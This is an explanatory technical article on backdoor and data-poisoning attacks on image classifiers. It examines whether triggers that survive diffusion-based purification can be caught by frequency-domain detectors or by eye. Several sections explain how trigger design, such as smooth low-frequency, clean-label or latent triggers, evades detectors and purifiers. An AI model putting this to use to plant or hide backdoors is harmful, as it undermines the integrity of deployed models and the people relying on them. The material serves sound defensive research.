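# Can frequency-domain detectors or human inspection catch backdoor triggers that survive purification?

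## Backdoors, purification and the two ways of looking for a trigger

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input has a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. The classifier works as its owner expects on ordinary images, but gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when the trigger is present. Backdoors are related to adversarial examples, which are small perturbations that make even an honestly trained model go wrong. Building an adversarial example requires finding a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can choose almost freely what triggers it.

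Purification alters every image to destroy a possible trigger while keeping the content, often by adding noise and having a generative model rebuild the picture (regeneration). A frequency-domain detector judges an image by the strength of its coarse and fine spatial patterns instead of by its pixels. A person can also inspect the picture by eye. Some triggers survive purification, and the question is whether the detector or the person would catch them.

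### One poisoned image, from training set to road

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They poisoned photographs of stop signs by pasting a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the foot of the sign and changing the label to "speed limit".

That photograph then enters the training set among thousands of ordinary ones. The network learns what a stop sign looks like from the ordinary photographs, but to fit the poisoned ones it must give the yellow square more weight than the sign around it. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was there. The owner, unaware of the poisoning, tests the finished model on held-out photographs. The results look normal because none of these contains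 a yellow square. Average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned photographs. But the model classified stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The 90.3% is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) excludes images that already belong to that class. This matters when the ASR is low. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% if those images were counted and 0% if they were excluded. An ASR therefore needs to be compared with a no-trigger level, which is how often the model predicts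 the attacker's class when no trigger is present.

The poison rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger, but authors use different denominators. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide by the whole training set. By that measure, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed a poison rate of less than 0.01% for an ASR above 90% in face-recognition experiments, or about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, divide by the target class alone, so their poison rate of 20% would be 2% of a training set with ten equal classes.

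### Dirty labels and clean labels

The stop sign labelled "speed limit" is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters an image and also gives it a false label. False labels are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. They then inspected by hand the images whose labels least matched the classifier's predictions. About 20 of the first 300 or so were poisoned, whereas a random draw of 300 would have contained fewer than one on average.

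In a clean-label attack the altered images keep their correct labels, so this kind of mismatch never arises. Correct labels also make the attack weaker, because the network can learn the label "bird" from the bird in the picture and has little need to rely on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues confined the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, even poisoning 25% of the target class lifted the ASR above 50% for only one class. They got the attack to work by first altering the poisoned images slightly, so that their content became harder to classify and the trigger became the easier cue. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes in its review of the field that clean-label attacks generally need higher poison rates and reach lower success rates. Xiang and colleagues re-ran six earlier attacks under clean-label conditions on six small data sets and found average ASRs between 2%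 and 25%, while their own attack averaged 72%.

Correct labels protect the attacker only in the training set, since an input at test time has no label to check it against. Turner and colleagues point out that an attacker can also train the model on a faint trigger and present a strong one at test time, if nobody examines the inputs. In that case, an inspector who finds nothing in the training data learns little about how visible the trigger will be at test time.

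### What a trigger changes

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the poisoned image as a mixture, pixel by pixel, of the original image x and a trigger pattern t:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · t

A patch such as the yellow square has an α of 1 inside a small area and 0 elsewhere, while a faint overlay has a small α across the whole picture. Chen and colleagues used such overlays, including a cartoon cat blended weakly into every poisoned photograph.

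Other triggers do not fit the formula so neatly. The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a smooth, slight warp that moves the picture's own pixels and adds no new content. Nguyen and Tran chose it because people are bad at noticing small geometric distortions, though they are good at noticing something that does not belong in a picture. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) changes a fixed set of medium and high frequencies in the colour channels, to which the eye is less sensitive than to brightness. This spreads a tiny change in the pixels over the whole image.

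A trigger can also be an everyday object. Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses, and the face-recognition system identified anyone who wore them in front of the camera as the person the attacker had chosen. Abbasi and colleagues report that sunglasses, stickers and similar objects work under many conditions but depend on placement, viewing angle and image quality. A viewer can see the glasses clearly but has no reason to suspect them.

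The newest kind of trigger is added earlier, while the image is still being generated. Xiang and colleagues poison pictures that a generator produces to enlarge a small training set. Partway through generation, they alter the latent representation, the internal array of numbers from which the generator makes the image. The remaining steps turn the alteration into picture content, which makes it less visible.

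Most published evidence on defences concerns the easier end of this range. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, found that most evaluations used simple visible patches and few considered clean-label attacks. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, whose images are about 30 pixels wide, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs.

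### Where the defender can step in

A defender can purify or inspect images either in the training set, before training, or as they are input to a deployed model. Before training, the defender has time and labels, and aims to keep the backdoor from forming. After deployment, the defender gets one image at a time, with no label and little time to check it, and must assume that the model already contains the backdoor.

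What counts as failure depends on whether the defender purifies training data or test inputs. Purifying the training data fails if enough of the trigger remains in enough images for the model to learn it. The attacker can then present the trigger intact at test time, unless the defender also purifies inputs. When the defender purifies a test input, the model has already learned the trigger, so the purifier has to break it in the image the attacker submits. A success rate measured in one setting therefore does not carry over to the other.

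Purifying images is also different from repairing the model. In a repair, the defender leaves the images alone and changes the network's weights, for instance by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Such work is common, and Abad and colleagues count nearly 60% of defences as acting after training, a group that includes both model repair and input screening. Cleaning the data before training is rare.

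### An image as a sum of waves

Frequency-domain detectors usually start from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns, from very coarse to very fine, and records how much of each pattern the image contains. No information is lost, and the inverse transform gives the pixels back. For a single row of N pixels x₀, x₁, …, the amount of pattern k is

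D(k) = w(k) · Σ xₙ · cos[π(n + ½)k / N]

where the sum runs over all pixels n, and w(k) is a scaling factor, √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) otherwise. The term k = 0 reflects the average brightness, and higher k means finer stripes. For a whole picture one multiplies a horizontal cosine by a vertical one, as Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) do in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*.

Four pixels are enough to show the effect. Take a row that brightens steadily, and change it in two ways of roughly equal size.

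| Row | Pixels | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 (finest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 230.0 | −22.3 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Alternating change (+5, −5, +5, −5) | 105, 105, 125, 125 | 230.0 | −18.5 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| Gradual change (+6, +2, −2, −6) | 106, 112, 118, 124 | 230.0 | −13.4 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The alternating change makes the finest coefficient almost five times as strong. The gradual change goes almost entirely into the coarse coefficient k = 1, which was already strong in the clean row. A smooth trigger is one that, like the gradual change, has little high-frequency content.

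The contrast is sharper in natural photographs. Zeng and colleagues, citing vision research from 1987 and 1992, put the average spectrum of natural images at roughly 1/f^α, where f is the frequency along one axis and α is about 2. If this describes power (the squared strength of a coefficient), doubling the frequency leaves a quarter of the power. Power falls this way because colours mostly change gradually across a picture and sharp edges are scarce. In an image 32 pixels wide, f runs from 1 to 31, so the finest pattern has about a thousandth of the power of the coarsest. If a clean image has 961 units of power at the coarse end and 1 at the fine end, a trigger that adds 10 units to each raises the first by about 1% and multiplies the second by 11.

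This is the only reason to hope that a trigger will show up in an image's spectrum. But the law describes an average, and a single photograph of gravel or printed text has far more fine detail than most. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's choice: high-frequency triggers are harder to see but can be erased by a smoothing filter, while low-frequency triggers survive the filter but cause visible oddities if they are too strong.

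### Detection rate and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of triggered images that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate is not useful without the false-positive rate. Some papers report accuracy instead of the false-positive rate, on a test set in which half the images carry the trigger. The false-positive rate is then F = 1 + D − 2A, where D is the detection rate and A is the accuracy. For example, a detector with an accuracy of 80% and a detection rate of 95% flags 35% of clean images.

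Triggered images rarely make up half of a real collection. If 100 of 10,000 images are triggered, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 95 triggered images and 495 clean ones. About five out of six flagged images are clean, so somebody has to look through them all or throw good data away.

### Two meanings of survival

A trigger can survive in two senses. Its pattern can remain in the pixels, and it can still activate the backdoor. Li and colleagues showed in 2020 that a trigger can do the first without the second. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. When they flipped the test images, the whole square remained but moved to another corner, and the ASR fell to about 1%. One would expect about the same rate without a trigger, because a ten-class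 model with 91% accuracy and evenly spread errors assigns about 1% of images from other classes to any given class. Moving the square by two or three pixels was enough to reduce the ASR to below 50%.

A trigger can also be altered without weakening the attack. Brightening the square's grey pixels did not change the ASR, though darkening them cut it sharply. In the same test, the flip barely changed the ASR of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack (95.6% before, 95.7% after), presumably because that trigger repeats its pattern in all four corners.

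A backdoored model responds to the trigger it has learned, which may differ from the one the attacker intended. Nguyen and Tran found that their first networks responded to pixel-level traces of the warping process instead of the warp itself. The networks learned the intended warp only after Nguyen and Tran added correctly labelled training images with other, random warps. The trigger then still worked nearly every time on photographs of a screen, where almost no pixel values can have stayed the same.

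The second meaning is the one that matters to a defender, so a surviving trigger is one whose ASR stays well above the no-trigger level after purification. The latent trigger of Xiang and colleagues meets this definition. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, its ASR fell from 98% to 78% after the training set was purified with DataElixir. But ASR does not show how much of the pattern remains in the purified images, or in what form, and a detector or human viewer can find the trigger only from that pattern.

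## What theory says about survival and detectability

The rebuilding step of regeneration is hard to analyse because it depends on what a particular generative model learned from its training images. The added noise is much easier to analyse, and it limits how well any person or program can still tell a triggered image from its clean original.

### The ceiling that noise sets

Let x be an image's pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and let δ be the change the trigger makes, so the triggered copy is x + δ. The purifier adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each value. An observer who knows x and δ receives one noisy image and must decide whether it came from x or x + δ. The observer's advantage is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for making no errors.

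Noise of this kind is equally strong in every direction, so the only useful measurement is how far the noisy image lies along δ. That measurement is a single number from one of two bell curves, each with standard deviation σ, whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart. Here ‖δ‖ is the norm of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best test compares how likely the number is under each curve. The advantage is largest when the cut-off lies halfway between the centres. Such a test flags the triggered image with probability Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) and the clean one with probability 1 − Φ(‖δ‖/2σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. So for every possible test

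advantage ≤ 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1

No test on the denoised image can outperform the best possible test on the noisy image, because denoising an image and then testing it is itself a way of testing the noisy image.

The backdoored classifier is also a test, since it either gives the attacker's class or does not, so the bound limits the ASR as well as detection. At a false-positive rate of p, the best possible detection rate is Φ(‖δ‖/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Replacing p with the no-trigger level gives the highest ASR a trigger can reach on purified test images.

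A faint trigger that changes every value of a 32×32 colour image by 8/255 has norm ‖δ‖ = (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, because the image has 3,072 values.

| Noise σ | Highest advantage | Highest ASR at a no-trigger level of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9995 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 7% |
| 6.9 | 0.10 | 2% |

Ordinary noise levels do not guarantee that purification removes this trigger. Noise with σ = 0.25 gives almost no guarantee, even though it is already heavy, at about 64 grey levels out of 255. At σ = 1, the typical noise is as large as the whole range from black to white, and the generator has to create most of the picture.

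The bound depends only on a trigger's size, so the denoiser may still erase a trigger whose ceiling is near 1. The outcome depends on whether the denoiser treats the trigger as natural content to keep or as a disturbance to smooth away. For example, a 3-by-3-pixel square that turns black pixels white has a norm of √27, or 5.2, so at σ = 1 its ceiling is 0.99, far higher than the faint trigger's. A generator might still paint over the square because it looks out of place.

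The bound also applies to only one image at a time. If 100 training images carry the same change, the evidence adds up as if a single change were √100 = 10 times as large. At σ = 6.9, the best advantage on one image is 0.10, but an observer who must tell a set of 100 triggered images from the set of their clean originals can reach 0.79. A network trained on purified images could in principle learn a trigger that nobody could reliably find in any single image.

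### The proof that regeneration removes watermarks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, used this argument against invisible watermarks, which are faint patterns that an owner adds to an image so that a program can recognise it later. Here the attacker regenerates the image and the owner wants the pattern to survive, which reverses the roles in backdoor defence.

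Many regenerators do not add noise to the pixels. They first convert the image into an embedding, an internal list of numbers, then add noise to that list and rebuild the picture from it. Zhao and colleagues assume that the watermark changes the pixels by a norm of at most Δ and that the embedding stretches this change by a factor of at most L. They then prove that at a false-positive rate of p every detector misses at least a share

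Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − LΔ/σ)

of the watermarked images. With L = 1 and Δ = ‖δ‖, this is the ceiling in the table above. The proof also runs the same way. The two noisy embeddings differ along a single line, the likelihood comparison is the best test on that line, and rebuilding the picture cannot improve on it. (The appendix divides by σ² at one step where the theorem has σ. The theorem is right, since dividing by the standard deviation is what brings the noise to unit size.)

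A second theorem bounds the error in the purified image. Suppose the purifier restores a clean image with added noise to within distance r of the original, except with probability q. Then it also brings the watermarked copy to within r of the *clean* original, except with probability at most e^(L²Δ²/σ²) · √q. For the faint trigger at σ = 1, with L = 1 and q equal to one in a million, the failure probability is at most 2%. At σ = 0.25 the exponential factor is about 10²¹, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Even the 2% bound guarantees less than it seems to, because no denoiser can accurately restore a small image from noise of σ = 1, and if r is larger than 1.74 the whole trigger still fits within the permitted error.

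In their 2023 experiments, regeneration removed at least 98% of the watermarks from three of four pixel-based schemes. The fourth, StegaStamp, changes the image most, and only a diffusion model with substantial noise removed it. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. This is the order one would expect from the theorem. Tree-Ring, which the theorem does not cover, puts its pattern into the random noise from which a generator makes the picture, so the result has the same kind of content as an unmarked picture but very different pixels. After regeneration with a diffusion model, the detector still found at least 99.8% of Tree-Ring watermarks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

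For a single test image, the theorem applies directly to triggers because it covers every detector, including the backdoored model. Its assumptions fit triggers less well. A watermark is meant to leave a photograph looking unchanged, whereas a trigger can be a pair of glasses. Even a trigger that people overlook can have a large norm, since a slight warp that shifts a sharp edge by one pixel may change the values there by almost the full range. The explanation for Tree-Ring's survival also fits Xiang and colleagues' latent trigger, but confirming this would require measuring how much the trigger changes the pixel values.

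The factor L is another weak point. Zhao and colleagues found that embeddings shrank the watermarks they tested, but they concede that L could be far above 1 for a pattern aligned with a weakness in the embedding of the kind that adversarial examples exploit. The theorem also does not strictly cover variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it, because the noise they add depends on the image. If such a model added noise to clean images but not to marked ones, the difference would reveal the mark.

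The measured watermark removal rates are weaker evidence about triggers in purified training sets. A watermark detector is fixed before anyone regenerates the image, so it fails once the pattern no longer matches. A network trained on purified images, however, can adapt to whatever remains of the trigger.

### Coarse triggers, fine triggers and the picture around them

The noise bound does not depend on whether a trigger is smooth or fine. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* that the distance between a clean and a triggered image is the same whether measured in pixels or in frequencies. The noise adds the same power σ² to every frequency coefficient, so before any denoising, a smooth trigger and a fine one of equal energy are equally well protected.

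Detection is different, because a defender who inspects a submitted image does not have the clean original. The picture itself gets in the way of the trigger, and natural pictures are strongest at low frequencies. Suppose that the coefficients of clean images vary independently and normally, with average power S(f) at frequency f. The best detector for a defender who knows the trigger then gives it the score

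d² = Σ |δ_f|² / S(f)

where δ_f is the trigger's coefficient at frequency f. The highest advantage is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, as before, with d in place of ‖δ‖/σ. If power falls as 1/f², a trigger at frequency 16 scores (16/2)² = 64 times as much as one of equal energy at frequency 2. Put the other way, the attacker could make the coarse trigger eight times as strong before it became as detectable as the fine one.

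The Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser for images under the same model, gives a rough idea of what a denoiser does. It multiplies each coefficient by S(f)/(S(f) + σ²), which keeps the frequencies where pictures are usually strong and suppresses those where noise dominates. In the table below, the noise is as strong as the average picture at frequency 8. The last column assumes a 32-pixel image shown about 4 cm wide and viewed from 60 cm.

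| Trigger frequency | Strength left after denoising | Detection score, original image | Detection score, noisy image | Cycles per degree of vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 50% | 16 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 20% | 64 | 13.6 | 2 |

(Each score is relative to that of a trigger at frequency 2 in the same column.)

In this model, the smooth trigger survives denoising almost intact and is also the hardest to detect. A defender should run the detector on the submitted image as well as the purified copy, because purification can never add evidence of a trigger and, based on the scores, it removes most of what makes fine triggers easier to detect.

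Qiao and colleagues also favour low frequencies, because these withstand both JPEG compression and smoothing and can be changed without visible damage. This reasoning comes from work on compression and filtering, so it does not show what happens under regeneration. They search for a trigger in about the lowest 18% of the spectrum and penalise large changes equally at every frequency. By the formula above, the restriction to low frequencies, rather than the penalty, would protect the trigger from a frequency-domain detector.

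Real photographs depart from the model because their fine coefficients are mostly tiny, with a few large ones at edges. A fine trigger on a clear sky is therefore easier to find than expected from the average. A diffusion model is also not a linear filter, so it may keep a sharp edge that the Wiener filter would blur, or replace a coarse tint that is unlikely under its learned distribution.

### What it costs not to know the trigger

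Like the detector, the backdoored classifier has to distinguish the trigger from the rest of the picture. In the model above, an ASR of 90% with a no-trigger level of 1% requires d to be at least 3.6. At that value, a defender who knew the trigger could catch 90% of triggered images with a false-positive rate of 1%. This does not depend on normal distributions, because the classifier's own predictions already separate triggered from clean images that well among images from outside the attacker's class. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) makes the related suggestion that a good attack should place triggered data far from clean data in a probability sense.

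An effective trigger can therefore escape detection only if the defender does not know what to look for. Such a defender might add up the squared coefficients, each divided by its usual power S(f), and flag images with an unusually high total. For 3,072 coefficients, the total in clean images has a standard deviation of about 78, and a trigger with d = 3.6 raises it by 13. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this detector catches fewer than 2% of triggered images, while a defender who knows the trigger catches 90%. A detector trained on examples of known triggers performs somewhere between the two, depending on how closely the new trigger resembles the examples.

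Human inspection applies a third weighting, the eye's contrast sensitivity, which is the inverse of the faintest contrast a viewer can see at each frequency. It peaks at a few cycles per degree of visual angle and falls off on both sides. At the viewing distance in the table, the trigger at frequency 16 is close to the peak and the one at frequency 2 is well below it. If the image shrinks to a thumbnail 1 cm wide, they move to about 8 and 1 cycles per degree, on either side of the peak, and the fine trigger may become the harder one to see. So the eye's weighting, unlike the detector's, depends on the screen and the viewing distance. Contrast sensitivity is also measured with stripes on blank backgrounds. In a photograph, content of similar coarseness masks a trigger, so the natural spectrum also affects how visible the trigger is.

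### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Frequency-domain detectors assume that clean images follow a natural spectrum and that images with triggers deviate from it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every defence needs an assumption of this kind, because without one a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted rendered hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other photographs then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". They also found that adding a small tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph could make the model predict "tennis ball", although nobody had planted that trigger. They cite earlier work in which antlers had the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. It is hard to say why a detector should flag the hats but not the tennis balls.

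Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate the impossibility claim with these examples but do not state it as a theorem. Their proof assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training image with the feature raises the model's output on other images that have it. They prove that if the trigger is stronger, by a large enough margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of images, the solution of a certain optimisation problem is exactly the set of poisoned images.

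That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution by training 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. After they removed the highest-scoring images and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was 83–85%, compared with 11–76% without a defence. The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the training set. The model had already learned the trigger so well that more poisoned images made no difference, so the method worked only after they trained on smaller subsets.

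This method searches a whole labeled training set, which takes a great deal of computation, and it cannot judge a single test image. The examples are more relevant to inspection. A hat used as a trigger has the same spectrum as any other hat, and it looks as innocent to a viewer as the reading glasses did. The mathematics of smooth triggers does not rule out detection in the same way, because a smooth trigger might still be unnatural in some way that a better detector could measure.

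### Backdoors that cannot be found in the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an untrusted company paid to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient program can detect, unless that program can also solve problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The proof concerns models, not images.

One construction adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the company wants. A customer who can only query the model will never find an input on which it differs from the honest version. But the model has to contain the matching public key, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, so a customer who found it could check every incoming input for a valid signature.

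Their other construction withstands a full inspection of the weights, but they prove this only for particular networks with one hidden layer. For one of these, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It later triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who obtained one triggered input and its original could find the vector by subtracting the original from the triggered input.

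The proofs do not guarantee that triggered inputs look natural in either case. They require these inputs to be extremely rare among ordinary data, which may give a defender who screens inputs something to look for. They also assume that the attacker runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that an attacker who only poisons the data could not hide the backdoor as well, because existing statistical tests can often detect poisoned data.

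Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the rule for which inputs are triggers is too hard for a defender to learn, it is also too hard to install. This holds when the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. Training that installs the backdoor has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. Kaneko's experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this result. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

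The proof does not depend on the type of network, so it should apply to dirty-label attacks on images. It does not cover clean-label attacks, which work through the images instead of the labels. It also covers only reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, not finding the first examples. A defender who has those examples can move from the 2% end of the comparison above towards the 90% end.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

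If detection can fail, a defender may prefer a defense that works whether or not a backdoor is there. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed running the model on many noisy copies of an input and averaging the outputs, which reduces the effect of any small trigger. Their theorem applies to models that output a number between −1 and 1. By the noise bound, σ = 1.3 is enough to keep the faint 8/255 trigger from changing the averaged output by more than 1, which is half of the range.

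The theorem also bounds the accuracy lost to averaging, but this bound is of little use for images. The added error is at most 2Lσ√d, where d is now the number of input values and L is here the fastest rate at which the *true* answer changes with the input. With 3,072 values and σ = 1.3, guaranteeing an added error below 0.1 requires the true answers for any two images, even all black and all white, to differ by less than 0.04, which is not the case in any useful classification task. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the defender can instead measure the accuracy directly. The defender also has to know roughly how large the trigger is, because an attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger.

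*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a further weakness of averaging against a malicious trainer. The trainer can corrupt the model's answers at a chosen input and everywhere around it, so the averaged answer is stable but wrong, while overall accuracy hardly changes. Purifying a test image carries a similar risk, because a purifier has to preserve the content, which keeps its output close to the original image.

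Their method queries the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. It assumes that the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, gets the model's outputs at both, and extrapolates linearly to estimate the correct output for the suspicious input. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on average is probably right at both. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates. The attacker cannot corrupt the result without making the model visibly inaccurate, and the defender does not need to find the backdoor.

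To keep the final error to at most ε, the basic version needs a model that is accurate to within ε/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input values. For a 32×32 colour image, the model must be about 61,000 times more precise than the final answer. An improved version amplifies the error less if the noise in the true labels is benign, and other versions cover polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. It is not known whether any of these functions comes close to deciding whether a photograph shows a stop sign from its pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues present their proofs as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in future.

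## How purifiers remove or expose a trigger

The effect of regeneration on a trigger is easier to measure than to prove. Nearly all the measurements come from researchers who propose a purifier and also choose the attacks to test it on. Their methods use purification to remove the trigger or to expose it. Exposure is possible because a triggered image usually changes more under purification than a clean one, either in its pixels or in the class the backdoored model assigns to it.

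### Watching the label change

*DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) both removes and exposes triggers in a training set. The defender does not know the trigger, the attacker's target class or whether the data is poisoned, but needs a diffusion model trained on similar pictures. The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data. This classifier learns any backdoor and responds to its trigger, so the defender can tell from its predictions when the trigger has stopped working.

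Each image then goes through five rounds. In each round, the defender adds 150 steps of noise and the diffusion model removes it in 150 steps. The last ten images from each round, which have almost no noise left, go into a candidate set. The classifier then labels all 50 versions.

The defender looks at how often the second most common label occurs. If it occurs five times or more, the label has shifted during purification and the image is suspicious. If it occurs less often, the defender compares the prevailing label with the one in the data set. An image whose two labels match counts as clean. If they differ, the image counts as poisoned, because the trigger must have stopped working in the first round. (As written, the rule does not cover sets in which a second label occurs one to four times. Going by the majority seems to be the intention.)

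Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a bird and labels it "airplane", and the data set also contains a clean photograph of a bird. The table shows what might happen to each photograph, with hypothetical counts.

| Image | Label in the data set | Labels of the 50 versions | Second count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered bird, trigger fails in round 2 | airplane | 34 bird, 16 airplane | 16 | suspicious |
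| Triggered bird, trigger fails in round 1 | airplane | 50 bird | 0 | poisoned |
| Triggered bird, trigger survives | airplane | 50 airplane | 0 | clean (wrong) |
| Clean bird, content intact | bird | 48 bird, 2 deer | 2 | clean |
| Clean bird, content damaged | bird | 41 bird, 9 deer | 9 | suspicious (wrong) |

When the trigger survives all five rounds, the poisoned bird image gives the same result as a real airplane image. The opposite error occurs when the noise destroys so much of a clean bird image that the classifier labels some versions as a deer.

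DataElixir can correct most errors of the second kind because it has the whole data set. In a dirty-label attack, the suspicious and poisoned images with the attacker's label come from many classes, so the labels in their candidate sets vary widely. Those with any other label are mostly damaged clean images of a single class. The defender looks for the class that stands out for how many suspicious and poisoned images it has and how much their candidate labels vary. On poisoned CIFAR-10, the attacker's class had an average outlier score of 5.4, above the threshold of 2, and on clean CIFAR-10 no class scored above 1.7. Only images with the attacker's label are replaced, so the damaged bird goes back into the training set in its original form unless "bird" is the attacker's class.

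For each image that needs replacing, the defender picks a version that differs a good deal from the original and usually gives it the label the versions agree on. For suspicious images, the defender trains a new classifier on the data cleaned so far, and first accepts its label only where it matches the most common label among the versions. The defender then decides the remaining cases with a second round of training.

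Zhou and colleagues tested this at a poison rate of 10%. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the detection rate averaged 97.9% and the false-positive rate 1.3%. The final ASR averaged 1.5%, and accuracy on clean images was 93.4%, slightly higher than without the defence. On a set of face photographs, the average ASR of four attacks fell from 96.7% to 0.4%, again with no loss of accuracy. The smooth trigger that Zeng, Park and colleagues designed in 2021 had the highest remaining ASR on both CIFAR-10 (4.6%) and Tiny ImageNet (2.1%). These rates are low, but the theory of denoising would predict that a smooth trigger ranks highest.

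A clean-label attack should in principle escape the test, because the picture already belongs to the attacker's class and its label should stay the same when the trigger disappears. Zhou and colleagues still report a detection rate of 92.8% for a label-consistent attack, perhaps because such attacks also distort the content, and the classifier mistakes what remains after purification for another class. A clean-label attack without this distortion would be harder to expose, which may partly explain why Xiang and colleagues' latent trigger did so well against DataElixir.

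Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn the traces that purification leaves behind. They assumed an attacker who knows the defence and purifies the triggered test images in the same way, so that these carry the same traces as the training images. The ASR was between 3.1% and 4.5% for five attacks. So the network learned very little from the traces of these triggers, but DataElixir removes all five triggers well.

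A purifier can also be compromised. When Zhou and colleagues trained the diffusion model on pictures containing the same patch trigger as the data to be purified, the attack success rate stayed at 99.8%.

### The same test on a single image

After deployment, a defender has one image and no label from a data set. The test is then to compare the class that the model assigns before purification with the one it assigns afterwards, and to treat a change as a sign of a trigger. Suppose that every triggered image gets the attacker's class before purification. If the trigger survives, the image gets the same class again and the test finds nothing. If not, the class changes. It follows that

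detection rate = 1 − ASR after purification

A detector based on a purifier that leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% therefore catches 95% of triggered images, but it catches only 22% if the purifier leaves an ASR of 78%. Adjusting a threshold would not help, because the test depends on the prediction that the attacker controls.

The false-positive rate is the share of clean images whose predicted class changes after purification. It is at least as large as the drop in clean accuracy (the share of clean images that the model classifies correctly). If purification lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 78%, it has changed the predicted class of at least 15% of clean images.

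In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) used DataElixir to purify only the test images, not the training set. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR over five attacks was still only 1.3%. But on Imagenette, which has larger photographs in ten classes, a faint noise overlay kept an ASR of 96.7%, and on the traffic signs of GTSRB, the WaNet warp kept 56.1%. Yu and colleagues explain that DataElixir leaves an image unchanged if it detects no sign of poisoning, so an undetected trigger bypasses purification. This also explains why clean accuracy on Imagenette was no lower than without a defence. High clean accuracy may only mean that the purifier left most images unchanged.

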